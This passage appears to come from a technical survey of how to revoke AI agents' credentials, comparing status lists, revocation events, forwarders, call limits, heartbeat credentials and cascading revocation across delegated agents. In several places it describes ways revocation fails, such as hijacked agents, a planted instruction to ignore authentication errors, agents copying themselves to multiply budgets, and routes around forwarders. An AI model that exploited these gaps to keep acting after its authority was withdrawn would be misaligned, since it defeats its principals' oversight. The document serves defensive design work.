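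An accumulator reduces what the gateway must download, but the gateway still has to obtain the current number, so it cannot check tokens wholly offline. Every remaining token also needs a new witness after each revocation. In the example, the witness for 3 changes from *g*³⁵ to *g*⁷. Subramanian and Sengupta list accumulators among their options for agents' tokens but concede that the cryptography is complex to manage. Looker and colleagues write that such approaches still have scaling problems in 2026 and that no standard for them exists yet. For most operators, a status list looks like the better choice for now.

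### Sending revocation events

Gateways download a status list on their own schedule, which may be too slow in an emergency. The issuer or an identity provider can instead send a message as soon as it revokes something. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol for such messages. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines event types for it, including "session revoked". South describes the framework as a way to spread revocations in near real time.

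Parecki explains that when an identity provider ends a user's session, it sends a "session revoked" event to an issuer, which can then revoke the tokens that depend on that session. A gateway subscribed to the same events could add the affected tokens to a local blocklist and refuse them, even if they are self-contained, without sending a query on each call.

Parecki's main criticism is that the event is only a signal, which its receiver need not act on. He proposes instead a command with a defined list of outcomes. South mentions another protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, which lets an identity provider order a service to "Unauthorize" a user's account and so end its session.

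Lost messages are a second problem. A gateway that receives no revocation events cannot tell whether no tokens were revoked or the connection is broken, and it keeps accepting tokens in both cases. Downloading the status list occasionally would catch any missed revocations.

The word "session" can also mislead the principal. OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout, an older standard for logging users out, advises services not to revoke refresh tokens issued for offline access (use while the user is away). An agent that works overnight is likely to have such a token. If the traveller clicks "log out everywhere" and the services follow this advice, her own sessions end but the travel agent keeps its access.

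In Ganesan's design, when the identity provider revokes the credential, the event goes to the program that controls the agent's keys, and that program destroys them. This also disables access tokens that the agent already has, because each use requires a fresh signature made with the key. But in the laptop version, the program runs on the same machine as the agent, and if that machine is cut off from the identity provider, the event does not arrive and the keys are not destroyed. The services should therefore record the revocation as well. The design allows for this, since each service checks whether the credential has been revoked before issuing an access token.

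### A forwarder that the principal can disconnect

Every mechanism so far requires the issuer or the gateway to support revocation properly, and some services do not. A principal can get around this by keeping the service's token in a forwarder, a program that sits between the agent and the service, and never giving it to the agent. When the travel agent needs to read the calendar, it sends the request to the forwarder, which attaches the token and passes the request on. If the traveller has switched the forwarder off, it refuses the request.

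The token remains valid throughout, so the forwarder works even with a service that accepts only a permanent password or key. South describes a similar gateway that accepts a modern agent token and exchanges it for the simple key an older service expects. Once the switch changes, the next request fails, without anyone having to update a list or inform another gateway.

All of this assumes the agent has no other route to the service. For this reason, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, proposes controls at two points. The first is the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, which holds the key needed to use the agent's credential and never passes it to the model. The second is the network, which restricts the addresses that the agent and any programs it starts can reach. Silverlock argues that even perfect control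 over tool calls is useless if the agent can open its own connection to the internet.

A large forwarder may consist of many copies, all of which must receive the order to disconnect. Silverlock's design has a procedure for tightening an agent's permissions after it touches protected data, and a disconnect order could use the same steps. Each component stops using the old permissions, clears its cached decisions and acknowledges the change. The harness cancels or finishes old work, and the network closes open connections or authorises them again. If any acknowledgement is missing, the harness withholds the protected data from the agent.

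The "finishes old work" option would be wrong for a disconnect order, because the old work may be what the principal wants to stop. The network step matters because a connection opened before the switch changed could otherwise keep carrying requests.

The forwarder should run on a machine that the agent cannot administer. If it ran on the agent's own computer, an agent with enough access could restart it or read the token from its files. On a separate machine, the forwarder's operator sees all the agent's traffic and becomes a target for thieves, since the operator may store tokens for many people. If the forwarder fails, the agent's work stops until someone repairs the forwarder.

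### Keeping the root credential with the principal

A principal can also keep the long-lived credential, the root, on a device or service she controls, and give the agent only short-lived tokens derived from it. When a token is about to expire, the agent requests another. To revoke the agent's authority, the principal refuses the request. Each token contains its expiry time, so no message has to reach the gateway, and this is the only approach that works when the gateway is wholly offline.

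In ordinary OAuth, the agent holds the refresh token, so a thief who copies it can keep renewing access until the issuer intervenes. In Ganesan's design, the agent gets only short-lived access tokens, and each new one depends on the mandate that the human signed. In Silverlock, a renewed credential cannot restore a permission that the system has removed, and it cannot extend the task beyond its maximum duration.

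Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals. An agent that runs for 24 hours needs 288 renewals with five-minute tokens, against 24 with one-hour tokens. Looker and colleagues cite the load this puts on the issuer as a reason to prefer status lists. Subramanian and Sengupta think five-minute tokens are viable if the agent's transactions finish quickly. A flight booking that takes six minutes would need a renewal before it finished.

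Refusing to issue a new token leaves the current one valid, and an agent making two calls a second can make up to 600 more calls in five minutes. South suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential allows, which caps the damage even if revocation is late. This suits fast agents better than a time limit alone, but it requires counting operations. If a credential allows 50 operations, two offline gateways will together allow 100 unless the issuer divides the 50 between them in advance. A gateway whose clock is four minutes behind will also accept a five-minute token for nine minutes.

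Where the renewals come from also matters. If the root is on the traveller's phone and the battery runs out, the agent loses its authority, which is safe but inconvenient. She may prefer to put the root on a server that renews tokens while she sleeps. That server is then effectively an issuer, and she needs an out-of-band channel to it.

### Okta's kill switch

Okta sells a product for managing AI agents. According to its support article, the product's "kill switch" was a manual procedure as of June 2026. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server associated with it. Once all three are disabled, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them.

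The procedure therefore only stops the agent from renewing its token, which is less than the term "kill switch" implies. If the agent receives a one-hour token at 11:59 and the administrator completes all three steps at noon, the agent can keep working until 12:59. Even explicitly revoking the token may not stop the agent sooner if the gateway checks self-contained tokens offline. An administrator under pressure could also mistake the agent's record for the whole agent because of its name, and stop after disabling it, but Okta promises the result only when all three steps are completed. Disabling the authorization server might interrupt other applications that share it.

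The principal has no role in this procedure, so an employee whose agent is deleting files has to find an administrator. According to the article, policy violations, anomalous behaviour and signals from the running agent do not trigger the switch automatically. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps. It lists automatic triggers as planned but not yet available.

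GitHub's revocation interface requires a copy of the token. An Okta administrator doesn't need a copy but has to remember to revoke tokens already in circulation. A good emergency control would let the principal block new tokens and revoke existing ones in a single action.

### The mechanisms compared

The table includes the two kinds of revocation request because introspection, status lists and accumulators have no effect until a principal's order reaches the issuer.

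| Mechanism | Who can start it | What must be online | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OAuth request (RFC 7009) | The client that holds the token | The client and the issuer | Access tokens, if the issuer cannot revoke them |
| Global Token Revocation (expired draft) | An outside party that the issuer has authorised | That party and the issuer | Access tokens that the issuer cannot invalidate |
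| Introspection (RFC 7662) | Anyone whose revocation order the issuer accepts | The issuer, at every query | Access based on a cached reply |
| Status list | Anyone whose revocation order the issuer accepts | The server with the list, at every download | Access at gateways with an old copy |
| Accumulator | Anyone whose revocation order the issuer accepts | The server with the current number, and a source of new witnesses | Access at gateways with an old number |
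| Revocation event | The identity provider or issuer that sends it | The sender and every receiver | Access at gateways that miss or ignore the event |
| Forwarder | Whoever controls its switch | The forwarder | The service's token, and any route around the forwarder |
| Refusal to renew | Whoever holds the root credential | Nothing, apart from working clocks at the gateways | The current token, until it expires |
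| Okta's kill switch (June 2026) | An administrator | Okta's administration system | Existing tokens, unless the administrator revokes them separately |

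## How much an agent can do before a revocation reaches it

An agent can usually keep acting for a while after the issuer records a revocation. In one minute of leftover access, a person who clicks once a second can make about 60 requests, while an agent that makes 100 calls a second can make 6,000. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives the maximum number of calls that each invalidation method can let through. The reasoning comes from processor design, where a core may keep using its own copy of data after another core has changed the original. A token is likewise a copy of a permission that was correct when the issuer created it.

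### The four bounds

Suppose the agent makes *v* calls a second, and start counting when the issuer begins the revocation.

- If the issuer pushes a message to the gateway and the message takes *d* seconds to arrive, the gateway accepts calls in the meantime. The agent can make at most *v* × *d* calls.
- If the gateway queries the issuer but reuses each reply for up to *c* seconds, the worst case is a positive reply that left the issuer just before the revocation. The gateway relies on it for the full *c* seconds after it arrives, so the bound is *v* × (*d* + *c*).
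- If only expiry ends the access, the worst case is a token that the issuer created just before the revocation. The agent then has the whole lifetime *T*, which allows *v* × *T* calls.
- If a token allows *n* calls before the agent must renew it, an agent that has already made *k* of them has *n* − *k* left, which is never more than *n*. The issuer then refuses the renewal.

Only the call limit is independent of the agent's speed. A faster agent uses up its *n* calls sooner but cannot get past them.

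In practice the delay is often about half the maximum, because a revocation can come at any point between checks. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gateway that polled for revocations every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start rejecting every request. The travel agent would be able to make about five calls in the average delay and ten in the longest.

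The bound for pushed messages also assumes that the message arrives. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a network of eight gateways and two receivers, with each receiver passing revocations on to four of the gateways. They then blocked one receiver's link to its gateways. Both receivers stored the revocation and reported success to the sender, yet 112 of 225 test calls still took effect in each of 30 repetitions. Those 112 were the calls that the researchers had routed through the isolated gateways, so the figure does not estimate how often such failures happen. For those gateways *d* had no upper limit, so a system that relies on pushed messages needs expiry or a call limit as a backup.

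### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin checked the bounds in a simulation that measures time in abstract steps. In the scenario designed to show the effect of speed, one agent synchronises sales records at a constant 100 calls per step, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start. The agent made 500 unauthorised calls with a pushed message that took five steps to arrive, 2,400 with checks every 23 steps, 6,000 with only the expiry of 60-step tokens, and 50 with a limit of 50 calls. Each method gave the same number in all ten runs.

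The runs confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about real networks or agents, because the agent's speed never varies and the simulator in effect multiplies it by delays that Parakhin chose. The paper's main result, a 120-fold advantage of the call limit over expiry, is the 6,000 calls let through under expiry divided by the limit of 50. With a limit of 600 calls, the advantage would have been tenfold. The comparison also favours checking over push, because it gives checking a network delay of one step and push a delay of five. With five steps for both, checking would have let through 2,800 calls instead of 2,400.

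Parakhin's other two scenarios give different rankings. In a chain of payment agents that each act about every second step, push let through 14.9 unauthorised calls on average, expiry 29.9, the call limit 32.3 and checking 35.3. The limit of 60 calls lasts such an agent about 120 steps, and the tokens in the expiry runs also lasted 120 steps, so expiry and the call limit would be expected to give similar results.

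In the third scenario, the agents suddenly speed up to 12 calls a step and a monitoring program triggers the revocation. Checking allowed the fewest unauthorised calls, 10.8, compared with 16.0 for the call limit and 108 for push, whose message took ten steps to spread. Expiry allowed 2,950.8, but the tokens lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation ran for 300, so none of them could expire.

### The travel agent's calls in dollars

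At the travel agent's two calls a second, plausible settings give the following limits.

| Method | Setting | Most calls after revocation | Cost if every call is a $500 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | The message takes 1 second | 2 | $1,000 |
| Checking | 1 second of delay, and replies reused for 60 seconds | 122 | $61,000 |
| Expiry | Five-minute lifetime | 600 | $300,000 |
| Call limit | 20 calls per token | 20 | $10,000 |

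The 20-call limit allows this agent one-thirtieth as many calls after a revocation as the five-minute lifetime does. The agent reaches that limit in ten seconds, so a revocation message allows fewer calls only if it arrives sooner, for example within a second. A slow agent can take much longer to reach the limit. One that reads the traveller's calendar once a day could keep using a 20-call token for almost three weeks after she revoked it. A sensible token would therefore expire after five minutes or 20 calls, whichever comes first.

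A call limit also helps because the principal cannot be sure of the call rate, *v*. The travel agent normally makes two calls a second, but a thief with a copy of its token might send 200 a second from several computers, and a five-minute lifetime would then allow 60,000 calls. The gateway can cap the rate with a rate limiter, which restores the time-based bounds on the number of calls. Parakhin objects that a rate limiter only slows a revoked agent down, whereas a used-up token forces it to return to the issuer, which refuses to give it a new one.

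The dollar figures are worst cases in which every call makes the largest possible payment. In normal work the travel agent might make 19 searches for each payment, so 600 calls would include 30 payments and cost at most $15,000. A hijacked agent could skip the searches and spend $300,000 with the same number of calls. Parakhin concedes that a call limit restricts the number of unauthorised operations but not their impact, and does not solve the problem of an adversary who picks the most damaging ones.

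If the principal wants to protect money, the grant should cap total spending. With a $1,500 cap, the gateway would refuse the fourth $500 payment no matter how long the revocation took to arrive. The survey by Zhou and Zhang includes ToolFence, a research system that checks whether an agent's calls stay within assigned budgets.

Other kinds of harm are harder to divide into units. One call may empty a mail folder or send a confidential file to a stranger. Reading is also a problem because an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after it loses access, as Parakhin notes. Even a limit of one call per token, which amounts to asking the issuer about every call, lets through a damaging call made just before the revocation.

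Delaying a single costly action can give a revocation time to take effect before the action executes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an agent that submits a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers extend block by block. A guard holds the trade for 64 blocks before it can execute, and a revocation needs about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner revokes the agent's trading rights five blocks after the trade arrives, the revocation is final at block 25, so the guard rejects the trade at block 64.

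The hold gives the owner roughly 44 blocks to notice the problem and act. If she had revoked at block 50, the revocation would have become final at block 70, six blocks after the trade could have executed. A hold therefore has to cover the human's reaction time as well as the network's delay. A booking service could similarly hold each non-refundable payment for ten minutes and check the token again just before charging the card, though the traveller might occasionally lose a cheap fare.

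### What a call limit depends on

The gateway or the issuer must keep the count of an agent's remaining calls, because an agent under an attacker's control could ignore its own count. In Parakhin's simulator, the agent keeps the count itself and requests a renewal when it reaches zero. The gateway must also subtract each call from the count before letting it through, and decide on calls one at a time. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together might both go through when only one is left. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee of Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks budgets, also assumes that the system admits actions one at a time.

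Parakhin's proof covers one token for one capability, and the limits on separate tokens add up. If the travel agent, the flight agent and the hotel agent each have a 20-call token, together they can make up to 60 calls after the traveller revokes everything. The travel agent could also make that many alone by requesting three tokens at once. Counting all calls against the grant is safer than counting them against each token.

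Copying an agent can multiply a limit in the same way. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200. In their design, a ledger outside the agents' control divides the predecessor's remaining budget between the successors, and restoring an earlier version of the agent does not restore money already spent. A call counter needs the same protection, or an agent could reset it by restarting.

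The lower the call limit, the more often an agent has to renew its token. Parakhin calculates that 2% of calls need a renewal with a 50-call limit and 10% with a 10-call limit. The travel agent, working around the clock with a 20-call limit, would renew its token 8,640 times a day, 30 times as often as with five-minute tokens.

### Heartbeat credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) addresses the case where an operator shuts down an agent but the child agents it started continue with their own credentials. It proposes making each child's credential depend on repeated proof that its parent is still running.

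1. At a fixed interval, such as every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message that contains the number of the current interval. This is the heartbeat.
2. When a child wants to make a call, the gateway sends it a random number. The child signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The gateway checks that the heartbeat is recent, that it comes from this child's parent, and that the child's signature is genuine. For this it needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

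Once the parent stops, its last heartbeat grows old and the gateway refuses the children's calls. No revocation message has to reach the gateway.

Deochake proves that a child can keep acting for at most *W*max + Δ*h* + *ε* after its parent stops, where *W*max is the greatest age at which the gateway accepts a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats, and *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's. If the gateway accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, heartbeats are 10 seconds apart, and the clocks differ by at most 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds.

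The interval counts towards the bound because the gateway measures age in whole intervals. It accepts a heartbeat from the interval that starts at 12:00:00 until three more intervals have passed, at 12:00:40. If the parent sends that heartbeat at 12:00:00 and then stops, its children can keep making calls for 40 seconds. The bound is still on time, so a faster child can make more calls. At two calls a second, a child could make 80.

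In Deochake's measurements, access lasted 39.2 seconds against a bound of 40. With two-second heartbeats, it lasted 7.8 seconds against a bound of 8. In a test with three levels of agents, the gateway refused the lowest-level agent after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated bound of 8, but Deochake still counts this as a pass.

Another test used five agents built on GPT-4o-mini. After the operator shut down their parent agent, agents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, the agents made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats affected only how long the agents could continue.

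Given this test, the paper's headline figures need some qualification. Its "zero post-revocation tool calls" refers to the period after the last heartbeat is too old. In that period, the gateway refused all ten attempts by an agent that had received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors. Without a gateway check, a similarly manipulated agent made 20 calls despite the safety rules in its own software. The 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with the lifetime of a one-hour token, and falls to 7.5-fold against a five-minute token.

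The guarantee holds only if the gateway received the parent's public key before any network failure. It also depends on the gateway's clock. If the clock runs 30 seconds slow, the window grows from 40 seconds to 70, while a fast clock makes the gateway refuse too early. The parent's signing key has to stay in protected hardware, because a thief who copied it could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and stopping the thief would require a message to every gateway. In Deochake's OAuth version of the scheme, tokens last up to 24 hours because the heartbeats are supposed to limit access. A gateway that skipped the heartbeat check would presumably accept such a token until it expired.

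Stopping the parent agent is most important. If the parent is a travel agent controlled by an attacker, it can keep sending heartbeats for the flight and hotel agents. The traveller is better protected if the top-level heartbeat comes from a server that she controls and the travel agent cannot operate.

Deochake also points out that total exposure includes the time before the operator notices a problem, and the same is true of Parakhin's bounds. If the traveller takes ten minutes to notice, the travel agent has already made 1,200 calls, so cutting the remaining window from 80 calls to 20 makes little difference.

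### When the gateway cannot reach the issuer

A gateway cannot distinguish a lost heartbeat from a parent that has stopped. Deochake simulated 100 children on an unreliable network and found that losing 10% of heartbeats caused 0.15% of legitimate attempts to fail. When the maximum age was 10 seconds instead of 30, 1.11% failed. If no heartbeats arrive, every legitimate child stops after about 40 seconds.

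One of Deochake's remedies is to give the children heartbeats for the next three intervals in advance, which lowered the failures from 0.15% to 0.01%. But the children keep those heartbeats when the parent stops, so by the same formula the 40 seconds could become 70, although he presents the remedy as no less safe.

A gateway that relies on the issuer for fresh information must also either refuse or accept calls during an outage. Deochake considers refusal the right default where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm. He adds that gateways using OAuth introspection accept tokens when they cannot reach the issuer, but he cites no evidence for this. The behaviour depends on how the operator configures the gateway. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* continued to accept calls until its cached information expired and then refused them, in all 1,000 test cases. Zhu and Wang's design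 denies or quarantines an action until current evidence arrives.

Suppose a booking service loses contact with the issuer for ten minutes while 1,000 agents are using it, and one of their principals revokes a grant just after the connection fails. If the service refuses everything, 999 travellers wait because of one agent. Refusing flight searches isn't worth that delay, since the revoked agent would learn only what an airline shows to anyone. Refusing payments is much easier to justify, because it would delay most of the other travellers by ten minutes, while a revoked agent making two calls a second could otherwise attempt 1,200 payments, worth up to $600,000.

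The gateway can therefore apply a different rule to each type of action, if it can tell from the request what the agent is trying to do. For the traveller, the rules might look like this.

| Action | While the issuer is unreachable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching public flight prices | Continue | A revoked agent gains almost nothing |
| Reading her calendar or mail | Continue for a minute, then refuse | She cannot take back what the agent has read |
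| Reserving a room with free cancellation | Continue for a few reservations | She can cancel them |
| Paying for a flight or deleting mail | Hold the request and check the token again once the issuer is back | She may be unable to undo it |
| Ordering medicine she depends on | Continue under a separate grant with a fixed amount | An interruption could do more harm than a wrong order |

Call-limited tokens are a compromise. Parakhin observes that an agent cut off from the issuer can use only the calls it has left, so it may keep working through a short outage but will stop during a long one.

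Parakhin also proposes choosing the invalidation method by type of work, with push for financial operations and expiry for bulk updates of customer records. The advice on expiry is hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which a fast agent updating sales records made 6,000 unauthorised calls under expiry, or with the paper's conclusion that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold time-limited credentials.

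Permission to keep acting while the issuer is down needs a time limit, even for harmless actions. An operator who expects outages of a minute may set no limit on calendar reads, but if the issuer stays down for an hour, a revoked travel agent can make 7,200 of them.

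## Revoking authority that has been passed to other agents

The limits on leftover access apply to a token that the issuer knows about. But the travel agent has passed parts of its authority to a flight agent and a hotel agent, and they may have passed on parts of theirs. To end all this access, the issuer or the gateways must be able to tell which tokens came from the traveller's grant. Whether they can depends on how the agents passed their authority on.

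### Narrowing a token online or offline

With token exchange, an agent asks the issuer to create the narrower token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised this request. The travel agent sends the issuer its own token and asks for one that lets the flight agent book flights and nothing else. The issuer checks the request, creates the child token and can record which token it came from. South writes that this simplifies revocation but causes delay, because the agent has to contact the issuer for every delegation.

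A child token can also list the agents through which the authority passed. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking this list over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six sets of rules. Without such rules, a gateway may be able to identify the hotel agent but not the travel agent that appointed it.

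An agent can also narrow a token without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token format for this. The format uses an HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message. Someone who sees the code cannot work out the key. Suppose the flight agent wants a seat agent to choose and pay for seats.

1. The issuer has a secret key *k*. It computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier) and gives the travel agent the identifier and *s*₀.
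2. The travel agent adds the restriction "flights only" and computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "flights only"). It gives the flight agent the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀.
3. The flight agent adds "under $50", computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "under $50") and passes the result to the seat agent.
4. A gateway that has *k* recomputes the three codes and compares the last one with the seat agent's. It then checks that the call satisfies both restrictions.

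The seat agent can add restrictions but cannot remove any, because dropping "under $50" would require *s*₁, which it cannot derive from *s*₂. Biscuit, a newer format, allows the same narrowing but uses public-key signatures, so a gateway can check tokens without holding a secret that could also create them.

### Why the issuer may not know about a child token

The issuer took part only in the first of those four steps. It has no record of the seat agent and may never get one if the gateways check tokens themselves. South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved" because there is no clear, immediate way to apply the traveller's decision to offline tokens that agents may already have passed on.

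Every macaroon that descends from the travel agent's token still contains the original identifier. If the traveller revokes that identifier, a gateway that checks its status will refuse all of these macaroons, including those the issuer has no record of. Madden (2024) describes macaroons that work with OAuth introspection, in which the issuer's reply takes account of restrictions that agents added later.

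Three difficulties remain. An offline gateway still does not receive notice of the revocation. The traveller also cannot easily stop the hotel agent without stopping the flight agent, because their tokens share an identifier and the issuer has nothing that identifies the hotel agent's copy. The travel agent could put a serial number in each copy and report it to the issuer, but a hijacked agent might not. Finally, an agent may have used its token to obtain a separate credential, such as an account with a hotel chain, that does not contain the identifier.

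### Cascading revocation

If the issuer has recorded every delegation, it can revoke a grant together with everything below it. The procedure is short.

```
revoke_cascade(first):
    waiting = [first]
    seen = {first}
    while waiting is not empty:
        grant = remove the first item from waiting
        mark grant as revoked
        for each child recorded under grant:
            if child is not in seen:
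                add child to seen and to waiting
```

The traveller revokes the travel agent's grant. The issuer marks it as revoked and finds its two children, the flight agent's and hotel agent's grants. It marks the flight agent's grant as revoked, finds no children under it, then marks the hotel agent's grant and stops. During this process, the issuer must refuse to create new children under a revoked grant. Otherwise the travel agent could request another child just after the issuer had read the list of children.

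In *xChk*, MacGuire (2026) reports a working service with a cascade of this kind. When someone deletes an agent, the service follows the recorded links from parent to child and revokes the descendants and their API keys. Starting from deletion has an advantage because, South warns, an agent that has only lost its access may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services. MacGuire's source code is private, and the paper gives no timings for the cascade.

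This method misses the seat agent. The flight agent gave the seat agent its token offline, so the issuer finds no child under the flight agent's grant. The issuer also misses any helpers the seat agent has appointed, even if they were recorded as its children, because it can reach them only through the unrecorded link between the flight agent and the seat agent. The procedure still ends normally, and the traveller gets a confirmation.

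The seat agent can go on buying seats if the gateway looks up only that agent's own token, because it will find no revocation. If the gateway also looks up the grants the token descends from, it finds that the flight agent's grant has ended and refuses the call. Checking these earlier grants at each call is therefore safer than relying on a search down from the revoked grant, as long as the token carries its ancestry in a form the agent cannot alter.

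*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker that creates every child token and checks every tool call, so that no child token goes unrecorded. Only the agent to which a token belongs may request a child of it, and the broker rejects the child of a revoked token. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could perform 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when its parent had handed over a broad token. This difference is largely because the set-up gave each helper a small task. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they tested their own demonstration program of about 160 lines. Like a forwarder, the broker works only if the agent has no other route to the service.

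### When an agent works for two principals

Suppose a conference organiser's event agent also uses the hotel agent to book rooms for speakers, and the hotel agent uses a payment agent to charge the cards. If the traveller withdraws the authority that the travel agent gave the hotel agent, a cascade that disables agents would stop both the hotel agent and the payment agent. The organiser's bookings would then fail, although he had revoked nothing.

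A system can avoid this by giving the hotel agent a separate token for each principal and revoking only the traveller's. It happens when a system revokes an agent's only credential, such as an API key in MacGuire's service. A cascade can also revoke too little if it covers only the first company's agents and another company runs the payment agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking one delegation and then working out who has lost all authority. They draw each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from the agent that gives authority to the agent that receives it. If *G* is the whole graph and *e* the withdrawn edge, the agents to disable are

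reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents connected to some principal by a chain of valid delegations from that principal, and the backslash means "except". An agent loses its authority only if every chain to it used the withdrawn edge. Searching the graph twice, once with the edge and once without it, finds the agents that lose authority. In the example, the two methods give the following results.

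| Withdrawn delegation | A full cascade disables | VERA disables |
|---|---|---|
| From the travel agent to the hotel agent | The hotel and payment agents | No agent |
| From the traveller to the travel agent | The travel, flight, hotel and payment agents | The travel and flight agents |
| From both the travel agent and the event agent to the hotel agent | The hotel and payment agents | The hotel and payment agents |

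The case in the last row is easy for programmers to mishandle. Withdrawing either delegation alone disables no agent, so software that works out each result separately and combines them will leave the hotel agent running after both principals have withdrawn their delegations. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 random sets of withdrawals, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. The case is more likely in an emergency, when an administrator may revoke many delegations at once.

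VERA lets a gateway check the result without querying a central server.

1. The company that runs the delegating agent signs each delegation.
2. The company that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that agent has accepted.
3. To withdraw a delegation, the first company signs an order that names it and adds the order to a log. Each log entry depends on the previous ones, so a gateway that has seen a later version can detect an attempt to go back to an earlier one.
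4. The gateway receives one valid chain for every agent that keeps its authority. For every disabled agent, it receives the complete list of accepted delegations and checks that none of the remaining ones comes from an agent that is still authorised.

Without the list in the second step, someone could hide the event agent's delegation and make the hotel agent appear to have lost all its authority. A signed roster of all agents similarly prevents anyone from leaving an agent out altogether.

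The method assumes that any one valid chain is enough, that the companies do not sign contradictory statements, and that the gateway has received the order. Liu and colleagues leave delivery to other systems, so caches and lost messages can still delay the order. The company that runs the travel agent, not the traveller, signs the withdrawal of the hotel agent's delegation, so the traveller needs an out-of-band channel to that company.

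To test VERA, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. When they withdrew 320 delegations to agents that had another valid parent, the cascade disabled the agent every time, while VERA always kept it authorised. Over 1,960 withdrawals in total, the cascade disabled exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. A cascade confined to one company did so in 49.0%, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a company boundary.

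VERA was certain to get a perfect score because the test used VERA's own formula to define the right answer. The test is more useful for showing how often the other methods give a different answer, though this depends on the workflows the researchers chose. Code from 28 outside applications offers some support for their choice, since 31 of the 47 graphs that Liu and colleagues extracted from it contained an agent with several parents. The time needed to check the proof looks acceptable. It was about 0.46 seconds for 2,000 agents, and a gateway does this check once for each revocation it receives, not for each tool call.

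### Moving a task to another grant

VERA determines whether the hotel agent may keep working, but not on which tasks. Suppose the traveller is due to speak at the organiser's conference, and she revokes the travel agent's grant while the hotel agent is halfway through booking her room under it. The organiser's grant keeps the hotel agent authorised, so it could finish her booking even if his grant doesn't cover that task. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this as laundering the first principal's authority through a shared agent.

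Their stricter rule applies to each task separately. The system records every set of grants that would permit the task without any superfluous grants, and which of these sets the task currently relies on. When a principal revokes a grant in that set, the task may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another set that is still valid and does not contain the revoked grant. Zhu and Wang call this step a rebind.

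In a case that passes, the traveller's grant permits the hotel agent to book her a $180 room for 14 May, and so does the organiser's, because he pays for speakers' rooms. Either grant is enough on its own, so the sufficient sets are {traveller} and {organiser}. The booking currently relies on {traveller}. When she revokes her grant, the system makes a new authorisation decision under the organiser's grant, checking that it is current and covers the remaining work. In a single step, the system then switches the booking to {organiser} without changing the room, date or price, and issues a receipt that nobody can use for a second switch. The hotel agent may then finish the booking.

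Suppose the hotel needs both the traveller's permission to receive her passport details and the organiser's permission to charge the conference's card. The only sufficient set is then {traveller, organiser}, so the booking has to stop if the traveller revokes her grant. The hotel agent can still book rooms for the other speakers. VERA's formula would wrongly allow the traveller's booking to continue, because it treats any single chain as enough. Liu and colleagues say that rules requiring several approvals need a different formula.

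Having an alternative on record is not enough. The booking in the first case still depends on the traveller's revoked grant until the switch happens. The switch must also cover the payment agent's part of the work, or that part needs a switch of its own. Each grant belongs to a numbered period, which revocation ends permanently. If the traveller authorises the travel agent again the next day, this does not restore the earlier booking, although the system could move it to her new grant by the same procedure.

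This precision requires a complete list of sufficient sets for every task and a reliable record of where the task's authority came from. If a record is missing or ambiguous, the system treats the task's status as unknown and cannot certify that the old authority has ended. Work already waiting in a queue needs separate controls, because it may run without the revoked grant being checked again.

The rule also establishes only that the organiser's grant permits the booking. He may not want to take over a booking that the traveller has just tried to stop, so for payments it would be sensible to ask him before switching to his grant. For a search of public room prices, VERA's simpler rule seems good enough.

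### Agents that copy, replace or restore themselves

An agent can also pass its authority to another version of itself. Some experimental agents rewrite their own code or start modified copies, while ordinary agents receive updates and their operators restore them from backups. In their paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang apply the idea behind the upward check to these versions. Their ledger divides the budget between copies and records which version descends from which.

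Suppose version 2 of the travel agent replaces version 1 and later produces version 3. Version 3's record contains the identifiers of all three. If the traveller revokes version 2's authority, the ledger adds version 2's identifier to a list from which nothing is ever removed. If a laptop running version 3 is offline at the time, nobody has to search for it. When it reconnects and attempts a tool call, the gateway finds version 2 among version 3's ancestors and refuses the call. An ordinary update ends the old version's access but does not put its identifier on the list, so the new version can continue.

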